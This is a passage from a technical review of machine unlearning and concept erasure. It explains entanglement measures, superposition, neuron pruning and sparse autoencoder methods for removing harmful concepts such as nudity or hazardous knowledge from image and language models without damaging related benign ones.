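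Cheng and colleagues' method first raises the error on aquarium fish while holding the error on the 95 distant classes steady. It then retrains the model on the other fish, but removes from each update the part that would change the average error on the aquarium fish or the distant classes. Protecting the average was not enough, because the aquarium fish that most resembled other fish became recognisable again while the model got worse at recognising the rest, which kept the average steady. The method therefore also penalises changes in the whole spread of errors. It sorts the errors from before and after, pairs them in order, and averages the squared differences.

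The result shows that overlap between a target and its neighbours doesn't determine the amount of collateral damage. But the method needs examples of the neighbours to train on, so a developer must know in advance what to protect. It may also suppress the target rather than remove it, because a classifier that labels other fish correctly and aquarium fish wrongly must still be able to tell them apart. The method does less well when the difference is subtle. On celebrity portraits where the forgotten and neighbouring photographs differed only in age and eyeglasses, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 25.5% on the forgotten ones and from 89.9% to 75.1% on their neighbours.

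### Harmful combinations of harmless parts

Pictures of a child and pictures of a glass of wine are each harmless, but a developer may not want a model to draw a child drinking wine. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combination from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, point out that most erasure methods don't address such combinations. They add that many different combinations can express the same theme. For example, a developer who blocks images of a child drinking wine still has to block images of a teenager drinking beer.

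In this case, the target is the combination of a child and wine, and neither concept is a target by itself. This differs from entanglement between a target and a neighbouring concept. Erasing either concept would prevent the combination, but the model could then no longer produce any pictures of children, or any pictures of wine. The developer needs to remove the combination while keeping both concepts.

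Erasing a combination of concepts is harder than detecting it. Suppose a model represents a child as (1, 0), wine as (0, 1) and the two together as (1, 1). A detector can find the combination by adding the two numbers and flagging any total above 1.5. Deleting the direction of (1, 1) turns the combination into (0, 0), but it also turns the child alone into (0.5, −0.5), which halves the child component and makes the wine component negative. This problem would disappear if the model had a third number that rose only when a child was drinking, but whether models have such features is an empirical question.

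In language models, the parts are pieces of knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) uses the term "latent information" for dangerous things that a model can assemble from training data that is innocuous or has legitimate uses. Deleting dangerous documents doesn't help when the training data contains none, and users can also supply a missing piece in the prompt. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) says that abilities can similarly arise from ordinary language understanding combined with reasoning, without any particular training example accounting for them. It adds that removing dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and beneficial uses, can leave blind spots in a model's own safety mechanisms.

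### Measuring overlap in the representation

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, introduced an entanglement score that later work calls the variance entanglement score. It compares a model's activations on the retain set R with those on the forget set S, before any unlearning:

ES = [ (1/|R|) Σ_{i in R} (φ_i − μ_R)² + (1/|S|) Σ_{j in S} (φ_j − μ_S)² ] / [ ½ ((μ_R − μ)² + (μ_S − μ)²) ]

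Here φ_i is the activation for example i in the last layer before the output, and |R| and |S| are the numbers of examples in the retain set and the forget set. μ_R and μ_S are the average activations over those sets, and μ is the average over all the training data. The numerator measures how widely each set spreads around its own centre, and the denominator measures how far apart the centres are. The score is high when the sets are widely spread and their centres are close together.

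In a simple example where each activation is a single number, the retained examples are at 0 and 2 and the forgotten ones are at 4 and 6. The centres are 1 and 5 and the overall average is 3, so the score is (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. If the forgotten examples move to 1 and 3, the centres are 1 and 2, and the score rises to 2 / 0.25 = 8.

Zhao and colleagues tested the entanglement score on image classifiers. They sorted the training pictures by distance from the overall average and drew forget sets of 3,000 from different parts of the order. On CIFAR-10, the sets with low, medium and high entanglement scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They compared each unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Every unlearning algorithm they tested did worse at high entanglement than at low.

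Methods that train the model to mislabel forgotten pictures did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a retained picture has nearly the same activation as a forgotten one, pushing the forgotten picture towards a wrong label also pushes the retained one towards it.

Because the score uses only centres and spreads, it can be high even when the two sets are easy to separate. If the retained examples are at −1 and 1 and the forgotten ones are at −3 and 3, both centres are 0 and the score is infinite, yet checking whether the absolute value exceeds 2 separates the sets perfectly. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) treats a variance-based score as a coarse measure and adds another based on how far the points in one set must move to match the other.

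The experiment also changed which pictures the model had to forget, and these may have differed in more than their overlap. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the data and algorithms fixed and training language models to differ in entanglement. They too found more collateral damage in the more entangled models.

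### Connected facts and what leaks

A different kind of score measures connections in the data. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether well-connected facts are more likely to survive unlearning. They built two graphs that link entities mentioned together in the text. One has 1,296 characters, places and other entities from the Harry Potter books, and the other has 1,550 entities from Wikipedia articles on US senators of 2000–2010.

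A prompt's score is the sum of the contributions of the entities it mentions. Each entity contributes the number of times it appears, multiplied by 0.85 for every link between it and the nearest of a few central entities. A prompt that mentions a central entity once and a minor entity two links away once scores 1 + 0.85² ≈ 1.72.

Shah and colleagues ran 1,200 prompts in each domain on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, and tried two unlearning algorithms. WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, retrains the model to continue the relevant prompts with generic text. GA+KL uses gradient ascent to make the model less likely to produce the text being unlearned, with a penalty for changing its output on other text.

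Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After WHP, the correlation was weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After GA+KL, it was negative in all eight combinations of model and domain, at −0.14 to −0.25. The researchers propose that WHP overrides the answer but leaves the underlying associations in place, while GA+KL repeatedly disturbs the parameters that many forgotten facts share, so it damages the best-connected facts most. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the models' answers and did not measure overlap in the activations.

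To test for causation, they rewrote prompts to raise or lower the score and measured the share of factual content in the answers again.

| Change to the prompt | After WHP | After GA+KL |
|---|---|---|
| Low score raised | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High score lowered | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

The rewriting was meant to keep the question the same, but it often changed how much information the prompt gave. For example, a prompt about Ted Kennedy voting against "the bill" was rewritten to identify the bill as the 2003 Medicare act and name three senators who voted with him. Such clues could explain much of the rise after WHP, but they can't easily explain the fall after GA+KL, where they should also have helped.

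Another result in the study fits the reversal less well. Prompts that appealed to authority ("As a Hogwarts records official, can you confirm...") had the highest average scores, yet after GA+KL they drew more facts than the plain versions from every model in both domains, by 5 to 17 percentage points. Shah and colleagues calculated the correlations within each style of prompt, so both results can be true, but style evidently has effects that the score doesn't capture.

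The score is also a poor predictor by itself. It achieved about 0.51 at ranking prompts that yield a fact above those that don't, where 0.5 is chance, perhaps because the opposite effects of the two algorithms partly cancel. A model that also used the algorithm, the domain, the size of the language model and the style of the prompt reached 0.80. When fitted on one domain and tested on the other, that model reached only 0.65 to 0.69.

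### Dangerous knowledge and toxic language

How well unlearning works depends on the kind of target as well as the algorithm. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, compared removing dangerous knowledge with removing toxic language in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For knowledge, they adapted RMU, a method that pushes a model's activations on dangerous text towards a random direction and holds its activations on ordinary text in place. The same approach reduced toxicity by only 2–3%.

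Atil and colleagues then trained linear probes to find a direction for toxicity at many layers of Llama 3.1. For most pairs of layers, the cosine between the two directions was below 0.5, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Separately trained probes can find different directions when several would work, so the low cosines don't prove that the model's own representation changes this much between layers. But the interventions also suggest that it changes, because toxicity stayed near its original level when they changed only one or two layers. Their final method changes nine layers, making the activations for toxic text perpendicular to each layer's own toxicity direction, and it reduced toxicity by 6–24%.

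Two concepts might share a direction in the network's early layers and have little in common in later ones, so a claim that toxicity overlaps with a benign concept has to specify the layer.

The methods are still far from reliable. Atil and colleagues score them from 0 to 1 by multiplying a measure of forgetting by a measure of remaining general knowledge. For toxicity, their method raised Llama's score from 0.34 to 0.43, but the other three models gained only 0.02 or 0.03. For dangerous knowledge, it raised Mistral's score from 0.28 to 0.43 and reduced Llama's from 0.29 to zero. The zero almost certainly means Llama's general knowledge fell to the level of guessing.

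Toxic language can closely resemble harmless language, such as other sentences about the same people. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to mislabel toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, then used unlearning to correct it. One existing method, SalUn, corrected most of the errors but reduced accuracy on harmless sentences about the same group from 95.5% to 57.6%. Their own method corrected about as many errors, and that accuracy fell only to 85.9%.

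### Benign and hazardous technical text

A question about patching a security flaw and a question about exploiting it may use almost the same words. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives three reasons to expect a language model to represent such questions similarly. The questions share vocabulary and syntax. The model's early and middle layers mostly build general meanings, and the difference in purpose emerges later. The model also stores more features than a layer has dimensions, so even unrelated features overlap.

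The claim about early layers rests mainly on previous research. Ronchetti measured how much space benign text takes up. On average, the directions that account for 95% of the activity on benign questions fill 11.7% of the dimensions in the first quarter of the layers and 8.0% in the last quarter. This shows that there is space left for an edit, but not how much of the hazardous text lies there.

The proposed remedy restricts the edit to directions orthogonal to the main benign ones. If the columns of V are the main benign directions, then P = I − VVᵀ removes an activation's components along them. Ronchetti changes a layer's weights from W to W + ΔW·P. For a benign activation h that lies entirely along those directions, Ph = 0, so the layer's output does not change.

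Protecting the benign direction limits what the edit can remove. Suppose that direction is (1, 0) and a hazardous question has the activation (3, 2). The edit can change only the second coordinate. If the activation were (3, 0), the edit could do nothing, because the activation would lie entirely along the benign direction.

Ronchetti applied the method to the last quarter of the layers in four models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, training them to get worse at predicting text about cyberattacks. The test used 519 pairs of questions, each with a hazardous question and a benign one from the same field. After training, Qwen3.5-4B answered 3.9% of the hazardous questions, down from 22.5%, and still answered every benign one. However, the test measures whether the model answers, not whether the answer is right, so it could miss damage to the benign knowledge.

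The edit seems to have mainly changed Qwen's willingness to answer, since its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity only fell from 49.3% to 48.0%. SmolLM3-3B answered nearly all the hazardous questions both before and after the edit, presumably because it had little tendency to refuse that the edit could strengthen. Granite-4.2-3B's score for hazardous knowledge fell from 38.4% to 28.1% (guessing would give 25%), but its score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%.

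## Neurons that respond to several things at once

The simplest way to erase nudity from a network would be to switch off the neuron that responds to it. This would do no other harm if every neuron responded to exactly one concept. Some neurons come close, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and in large language models a neuron with one clear meaning seems to be rare. Both kinds can occur in the same layer (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026).

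If a neuron responded to both nudity and sand dunes, switching it off would spoil the model's pictures of deserts. A developer who tested only pictures of statues and swimmers would not notice this damage.

### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles. To store a third feature, the network must use directions that overlap, so a feature that is present also produces a weak false signal, called interference, for others that are absent.

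Sharing neurons helps only when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Few pictures contain a trombone or a bandage, so the two features could share neurons and rarely interfere with each other.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with tiny networks trained on artificial data. Each input is a list x of feature values. A value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter one, h = Wx, and then tries to restore it:

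x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction for feature i, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance.

How the network stored five features in two dimensions depended on their sparsity. When the features were nearly always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

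A version of the network without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Its loss is roughly

L ≈ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. Storing more features lowers the first sum, but overlap between them raises the second by at least as much as the network gains. ReLU makes some overlap free. If two features point in opposite directions and only one is present, the reading for the other is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. The cost comes when both are present, because they cancel.

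*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as the natural candidates for superposition. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the pentagon's five features rarer, the other features' directions moved closer to its direction, and once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution no longer represented it. If real networks behave similarly, a developer who filters most but not all nude pictures out of the training data could end up with a nudity feature that overlaps more with its neighbours.

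### Deleting one of three features

For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is a triangle, with 120 degrees between each pair. Suppose the features are nudity, a statue and a museum:

- nudity = (1, 0)
- statue = (−0.5, 0.87)
- museum = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

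Deleting the nudity direction here sets the first number to zero. The statue becomes (0, 0.87) and the museum becomes (0, −0.87). Each keeps 87% of its length, but they now point in exactly opposite directions.

| Present in the picture | Activation before | Statue and museum readings before | Activation after | Statue and museum readings after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statue | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 and 0 | (0, 0.87) | 0.75 and 0 |
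| Museum | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 and 1 | (0, −0.87) | 0 and 0.75 |
| Both | (−1, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 |

The readings fall to 75% rather than 87% because later layers still read along the old directions. A statue alone and an empty museum both survive fairly well, but a statue in a museum disappears completely. Requesting each neighbouring concept separately would miss this, so benign concepts that often occur together need to be tested together.

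The example is probably worse than a real case for two reasons. The first is that the triangle is best only for features that occur independently. When two features tended to occur together, Elhage and colleagues' networks generally stored them at right angles, or side by side if there was no room. They stored features that never occurred together in opposite directions. A model trained on many pictures of statues in museums would therefore probably not store statues and museums at 120 degrees. The cancellation is more likely to affect benign concepts that seldom appeared together in training, such as a marble statue on a ski slope.

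The other is the number of dimensions. Deleting one direction out of two leaves a single line, on which any two features must point the same way or opposite ways. Deleting one out of 768 leaves 767 dimensions, so features can still point in many different directions. If a neighbour's direction has a cosine of c with the deleted direction, it keeps √(1 − c²) of its length, so a cosine of 0.1 leaves 99.5%. Large overlaps can still make neighbours interfere with each other. If two neighbours start at right angles and each has a cosine of 0.5 with the deleted direction, they end up with a cosine of −0.33 to each other and partly cancel.

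### Rotated features and correlated concepts

A neuron can be polysemantic even if its layer doesn't use superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating features away from the individual neurons also makes neurons polysemantic. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores bare skin as (0.6, 0.8) and water as (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron responds to both, so switching it off damages both. The two directions are at right angles (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0), so deleting the skin direction instead leaves water untouched.

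With superposition, the directions themselves overlap, so deleting one always damages the others to some extent. The features are still recoverable, which Shi and colleagues make part of their definition. They count features as in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover each of them with acceptable error. Recovery depends heavily on the type of decoder. With two very sparse features in one dimension, a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. This recoverability is the reason to hope that a better decomposition could undo superposition, and sparse autoencoders are the usual proposal.

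Correlation between concepts in the world is a different problem, and no decomposition of the activations can remove it. Elhage and colleagues found that when two features always occurred together and the network was short of dimensions, it merged them by storing their sum and dropping the difference. A model might similarly store wounds and blood as one feature if every wound in its training pictures were bloody.

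The best-known neurons in vision models that look polysemantic are probably a mixture of these cases. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) examined the half of CLIP that processes pictures and found a neuron that responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. These look very different but belong to one topic, so it is hard to call the neuron polysemantic.

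Other neurons responded to both a sensitive topic and a benign one. A neuron for Hitler responded to his face and to Nazi symbols and, more weakly, to German food. A neuron for the Middle East also responded to terrorism. Both pairs plausibly come from associations in captioned web pictures, so it would be wrong to treat them as evidence of superposition. Switching off the Hitler neuron might somewhat impair the model's handling of pictures of German food, and even a purer direction for Hitler might still partly represent that food.

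### Pruning the weights behind nudity

In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) tried to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 by finding the parts of the model that respond to them. They looked at the denoiser's 16 feed-forward layers, which process each position in the picture separately. Each layer computes a list of neuron activations and multiplies it by a weight matrix to produce its output. The method sets some of those weights to zero.

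1. Run the model on target prompts such as "a photo of a naked person" and matching reference prompts such as "a photo of a person", with the same starting noise.
2. Score each weight by multiplying its size by the overall activity of the neuron that feeds it.
3. Mark a weight if its score on the target prompts is among the highest in its row (the top 1% for nudity) and exceeds its score on the reference prompts.
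4. Repeat this for roughly the first ten denoising steps and set every marked weight to zero.

Each weight has the same size for both sets of prompts, so the comparison in step 3 depends only on whether the neuron is more active for the target. A neuron that responds strongly to naked people and slightly less to swimmers would pass the comparison.

The original model produced nudity for 796 of the I2P prompts and the pruned model for 47, a 94.1% reduction. The method removed less than 3% of the weights in the matrices it edited, or about 0.12% of the whole model. In a separate test on ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 1.7% of pictures on average and the other nine in 85.9%.

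That second figure is weak evidence about the effect on related concepts, because the English springer was the only dog among the ten objects. The others included a church, a golf ball and a chain saw. Chavhan and colleagues noticed separately that erasing the springer had also removed a few related breeds. They also tried to change the gender of people in 35 professions by pruning the weights that respond more to men than to women. This worked in 87% of cases on average, but some of the failures removed too much, erasing the person altogether.

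In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) reran the method on other models and compared it with their own, which uses a sparse autoencoder to decide how to retrain one block of the denoiser. The table gives their results for nudity. "Forgotten" is the share of pictures in which a classifier no longer found the target, and FID measures damage to other pictures.

| Model | ConceptPrune: forgotten | ConceptPrune: FID | Xiahou and colleagues' method: forgotten | Xiahou and colleagues' method: FID |
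|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 69.6% | 91.4 | 96.0% | 93.6 |
| SDXL | 100% | 258.8 | 99.2% | 45.7 |
| SDXL-Turbo (four steps) | 71.2% | 45.8 | 97.6% | 39.1 |

On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, pruning removed nudity completely but apparently ruined much else. Xiahou and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to list the 20 most active features before and after pruning. The two lists had little in common, even on prompts without the target concept. The researchers attribute this to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several concepts.

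This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't test it, because nobody measured what else the pruned neurons respond to. The settings may also have suited SDXL badly, since Chavhan and colleagues chose them mainly for Stable Diffusion 1.5. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is much closer to version 1.5, pruning did slightly less damage than the rival method but also removed less of the target concept. Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison based on sparse autoencoder features may favour methods that use them.

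Pruning becomes harder when there are several concepts to remove. Chavhan and colleagues combine the weights marked for each concept, and they warn that erasing a very large number of objects may reduce image quality. *Forget-It-All* also masks neurons, but it was designed to remove several concepts because methods built for one often work poorly on more.

### A "single neuron" that is really a direction

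*A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that suppressing one neuron is enough to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The neuron is a latent in a sparse autoencoder, a small network that is not part of Stable Diffusion itself and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Here the dictionary has 3,072 entries, and each activation is a list of 768 numbers inside the text encoder. Suppressing a latent means subtracting a multiple of its direction from the activation, which can change all 768 numbers at once.

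To find the latent, He and colleagues generated 100 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". They kept the latents that were active only for the first kind of prompt and ranked them by how often and how strongly they were active, which put latent 2755 first.

Suppressing this one latent reduced NudeNet's detections on I2P from 646 to 25. Excluding detections of feet, bellies and armpits, the count fell from 304 to 7. Suppressing 20 latents reduced the total only from 25 to 17, so most of the effect came from a single direction.

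Chavhan and colleagues had also tried pruning the text encoder, which reduced nudity by only 9.1%. The two experiments used different measures and slightly different models, so their results can't be compared precisely. Still, the gap between them is what one would expect if the text encoder represents nudity along a direction that doesn't correspond to any small group of neurons.

The evidence that the method spares benign concepts is weaker. The CLIP score on COCO captions hardly changed (31.34 before, 30.97 after), but those captions describe everyday scenes, not benign images that resemble nudity or violence. The prompts that He and colleagues used to define nudity include a naked statue in a museum with "classical sculpture details", and those for violence include a still life of bloody bandages and medical supplies. Their method therefore treats some of the benign concepts most similar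 to nudity and violence as part of the target.

Another reason to test neighbours is that, according to the published formula, every prompt gets the same change, because the amount subtracted depends on words such as "naked" and not on the user's prompt. In the three-feature example, subtracting 0.8 of the nudity direction from an activation of (0, 0) gives (−0.8, 0), which a later layer would decode as weak statue and museum features, at 0.4 each. The COCO results suggest that such effects are small for ordinary scenes.

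Violence was harder to remove. The share of I2P violence prompts that produced an image judged inappropriate fell from 40.1% to 17.7%, but two older methods in the comparison did better. This may be because "violence" covers blood, weapons and fighting, which don't necessarily share a direction.

### Doubts about the account

Nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* treats polysemanticity as a direct consequence of superposition, but the rotation example shows that it needn't be. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over from toy networks to real ones. In a toy network, the researcher chooses the features and can check whether they outnumber the dimensions. In a trained image generator, the features are usually unknown, as Shi and colleagues stress, so researchers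 have to estimate them with the same tools they want to test.

The reason neurons are polysemantic affects how much a better erasure method could achieve. If most of them respond to several features only because the features lie along orthogonal directions that don't line up with individual neurons, a developer who finds those directions can delete one without damaging the others. If superposition is common, even the right direction overlaps with its neighbours, so the edit has to be nonlinear or it will do some damage. Overlap may affect the weights as well as the activations. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider this a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, not just on one input.

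A concept may not have a single direction. Elhage and colleagues assume that features are directions, mainly because networks consist largely of linear operations, which can read a direction in one step. They accept that other arrangements are possible but expect them to be inefficient. Suppose a model stored the angle of a raised arm as a point on a circle. Deleting one direction would flatten the circle into a line. The model could no longer tell some angles apart, but it could still represent raised arms.

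A concept can also consist of several features, each with its own direction. Xiahou and colleagues removed nudity in SDXL-Turbo by suppressing a single latent. For "church", they suppressed each of the five most active latents separately, and none of these attempts removed churches completely. Whether a concept counts as one direction depends partly on what the researcher calls a feature.

How clearly a concept separates from others can also vary by layer. In *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied text-to-video models and found that different concepts stand out most clearly at different depths of the text encoder. Many features active for a target concept were also used for other content. Their method therefore searches for the layer with the clearest separation and gives less weight to features that are active on related prompts without the target. When the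 target was a French horn, the share of video frames showing one fell from 70.4% to 7.8%, compared with 26.8% for the best earlier method. The methods also differ in other ways, so this advantage can't be attributed to the choice of layer alone.

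## Whether sparse autoencoders find a separate feature for a harmful concept

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few latents from a large dictionary, are the most common tool for separating features that share neurons or overlap. If one latent represented only nudity, a developer could suppress it without affecting images of statues or swimmers. Several teams that looked for such a latent in image generators have ended up with very different numbers of latents for the same concept.

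### From activations to latents and back

Cywiński and Deja (2025) followed the usual procedure in *SAeUron*, an erasure method for Stable Diffusion. They ran 81,600 short prompts and recorded the output of a cross-attention block at each of 50 denoising steps. Each recording is a 16 by 16 grid with 1,280 numbers at every position. The numbers at each position form one training example, x, which the autoencoder processes in three steps.

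1. The encoder subtracts an offset and multiplies by a matrix: v = W_enc(x − b_pre). The result has 20,480 numbers, one for each latent.
2. Top-k selection keeps the largest values and sets the others to zero: z = TopK(v). Here k is 32.
3. The decoder turns what remains back into an activation: x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, so x̂ is the offset plus a sum of 32 directions, each multiplied by its latent's value.

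Training adjusts the matrices and offset to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α L_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error. Some latents stop responding to anything during training, and L_aux trains these "dead" latents to reconstruct activations too, so that they can become useful. Its weight, α, is 1/32. The training doesn't specify which concepts to look for. The hope is that when the autoencoder can use only 32 latents at a time, the most efficient way to describe an activation is with latents that correspond to real features.

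The three-feature example from the previous section shows why this could help. Deleting the nudity direction also weakened the reading for a statue, because the two directions overlap. An autoencoder with the same three directions and k = 1 would give a statue the values −0.5 for nudity, 1 for statue and −0.5 for museum, and keep only the largest, 1. Suppressing the nudity latent would then not affect the statue, because that latent is already at zero. Top-k selection makes the edit nonlinear, so it can leave a benign concept intact even when its direction overlaps with the harmful one.

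To find the latents for a target concept, Cywiński and Deja compare samples with and without it. Latent i gets the score

score_i = μ_i(target) / Σ_j μ_j(target) − μ_i(other) / Σ_j μ_j(other)

where μ_i is the latent's average value at a given denoising step. The score is the latent's share of all activity on the target minus its share on everything else. If three latents average 6, 3 and 1 on nude pictures and 0, 2 and 6 on other pictures, their scores are 0.6, 0.05 and −0.65, and only the first is a good candidate for removal.

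While the generator runs, SAeUron checks whether each chosen latent exceeds its usual level. If it does, the method replaces the latent's value z_i with γ · μ_i(target) · z_i, where μ_i(target) is the latent's average on the target and γ is negative. It then decodes the result and adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. For example, if a latent has a value of 3, its average on the target is 2, and γ is −1, the new value is −6. Setting the latent to zero would remove its contribution, but this edit also pushes the activation in the opposite direction. For objects, the chosen γ ranged from −1 for waterfalls to −30 for cats.

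SAeUron needed to suppress an average of only 1.9 latents per object. A simple classifier could identify the object fairly well from those latents alone at most denoising steps, and maps of their activity matched the object's outline. However, the classifier also did much better than chance with the same number of latents picked at random, so some information about the object must lie outside the latents that SAeUron suppresses.

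### Two latents or 205

Cassano and colleagues compared SAeUron on nudity with their own method, SAEmnesia, which trains the dictionary with labels. It takes the latent with the highest score for each concept and adds a term to the loss:

L_CA = −log σ(v_c)

Here v_c is the assigned latent's value before top-k selection, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the latent becomes more active on pictures whose prompt names the concept. Other terms keep overall activity low and discourage object latents from rising and falling together with style latents.

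For the nudity test, sparse autoencoder training used Stable Diffusion 1.4's activations for 30,000 COCO captions. The test counted NudeNet detections in images generated from the I2P prompts. The last column of the table totals only the detections of female breasts and of male and female genitals.

| Method | Latents changed | All detections | Breasts and genitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0 | 743 | 291 |
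| SAeUron | 205 | 18 | 5 |
| SAEmnesia | 1 | 47 | 14 |
| SAEmnesia | 2 | 9 | 4 |

SAEmnesia with two latents leaves half as many detections as SAeUron, but nearly all of the difference comes from body parts such as armpits. On the narrower count, the two are nearly equal.

The researchers supplied two prompts about nudity, "naked man" and "naked woman", so the number of latents came partly from their choice and doesn't establish that nudity occupies two latents once the dictionary is good enough. They also changed the strength of the edit, using a multiplier of −49 for one latent and −600 for two, so the drop from 47 detections to 9 could come from the second latent, the stronger edit or both. The two versions also have the same reported CLIP score (30.98) and FID (14.72), which would be a strange coincidence if such different edits had been measured separately.

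The figure of 205 is also a poor measure of how many latents represent nudity. SAeUron selects every latent whose score is above a chosen percentile, and 205 is 1% of a dictionary with 20,480 entries, the size that Cywiński and Deja used for objects. A stricter threshold would have given a smaller number. An earlier method described above, which edits the text encoder, got most of its effect from a single latent.

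Labels concentrated concepts to some extent. For flowers, the highest score rose from 0.017 to 0.040. A score is a difference between shares of activity, so even the dedicated latent's share of all activity was only about four percentage points higher when flowers were present. When the researchers tried to concentrate concepts further by raising the weight of the labelled loss from 3 to 10, the generator produced completely white images.

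Labels didn't separate the most similar concepts either. Cats and dogs had the same most active latent at 10 denoising steps in SAeUron's dictionary, and also at 10 in the version of SAEmnesia used for the main results. L_CA rewards a latent for responding to cats but doesn't penalize it for responding to dogs, and the term that discourages shared activity applies only between objects and styles. A nude and a marble statue would both count as objects, so this scheme does little to separate similar harmful and benign concepts, which is where erasure most needs separation.

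### Why the whole person can disappear

Xiahou and colleagues used public dictionaries that weren't trained for erasure. Their method, Concept Acupuncturist, searches four cross-attention blocks of SDXL-Turbo for the latent with the highest score, then adds every latent in the same block that scores at least a fifth as high. It selected two latents each for nudity and Van Gogh's style, but eight for churches and nine for parachutes. After erasure, a classifier no longer found the target in 94.2% of pictures generated in one step for nudity, 84.4% for churches and 45.6% for parachutes.

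The researchers suggest that a church's visible parts, such as spires and walls, need separate latents, and that the dictionaries' training data may have contained too few varied examples. The counts may also exaggerate how much more concentrated nudity is, because the two concepts were tested with different kinds of comparison prompts. For nudity, the researchers compared matched prompts with and without the concept, so the prompts differed mostly in nudity itself. For churches, the comparison prompts showed other objects, so latents for stone, sky or buildings in general could score highly without being specific to churches.

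On some test prompts, the nudity edit also removed the entire person instead of just the nudity. Xiahou and colleagues explain that their method doesn't specify what should replace the target. Other methods steer "naked" towards an alternative such as "clothed", so the generator still has a person to draw. Concept Acupuncturist trains the block to reproduce activations with the nudity latents pushed below zero, and a picture without the person can fit those activations.

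This explanation fits the finding that a milder push reduced the problem. But it doesn't rule out entanglement, because the nudity latents might also partly represent a human figure. According to earlier work that the researchers cite, the block containing these latents mainly controls a picture's overall composition, so an edit there could plausibly affect whether a person appears at all. People still appeared in pictures made from unrelated prompts, so the model had not lost its general ability to draw them. Replacing the same latents with "clothed" ones and checking whether the person returns could help separate the two explanations.

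For a developer, the cause matters less than the result. If an anatomy teacher asks for a figure and gets an image of an empty room, the model has lost a benign ability, whether the harmful and benign concepts shared a latent or the removed content had no replacement.

### Training related concepts apart

Training encourages an ordinary SAE to share latents between related concepts. For example, one latent for bare skin can help describe both nude figures and statues, which leaves more of the 32 places for other things. In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that the latents selected for different objects in SAeUron's dictionary often overlapped, so suppressing one object's latents could damage another object.

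Their method, SAEParate, adds a contrastive loss, which pulls samples of the same concept together and pushes others apart. It first averages the latents over the picture, giving more weight to positions that attend to the concept's words in the prompt. This produces one vector for each sample, which it scales to length 1 and calls u. For a sample i and another sample j of the same concept, the loss is

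−log [ exp(u_i · u_j / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(u_i · u_k / τ) ]

The sum covers all the other samples in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.1, a second picture of the concept has a similarity of 0.9 with the first, and the only unrelated picture has a similarity of 0.8. The fraction is then 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the unrelated picture's similarity falls to 0.1, the loss is nearly zero. The encoder also has an extra nonlinear layer, because a single layer could not separate the concepts well enough.

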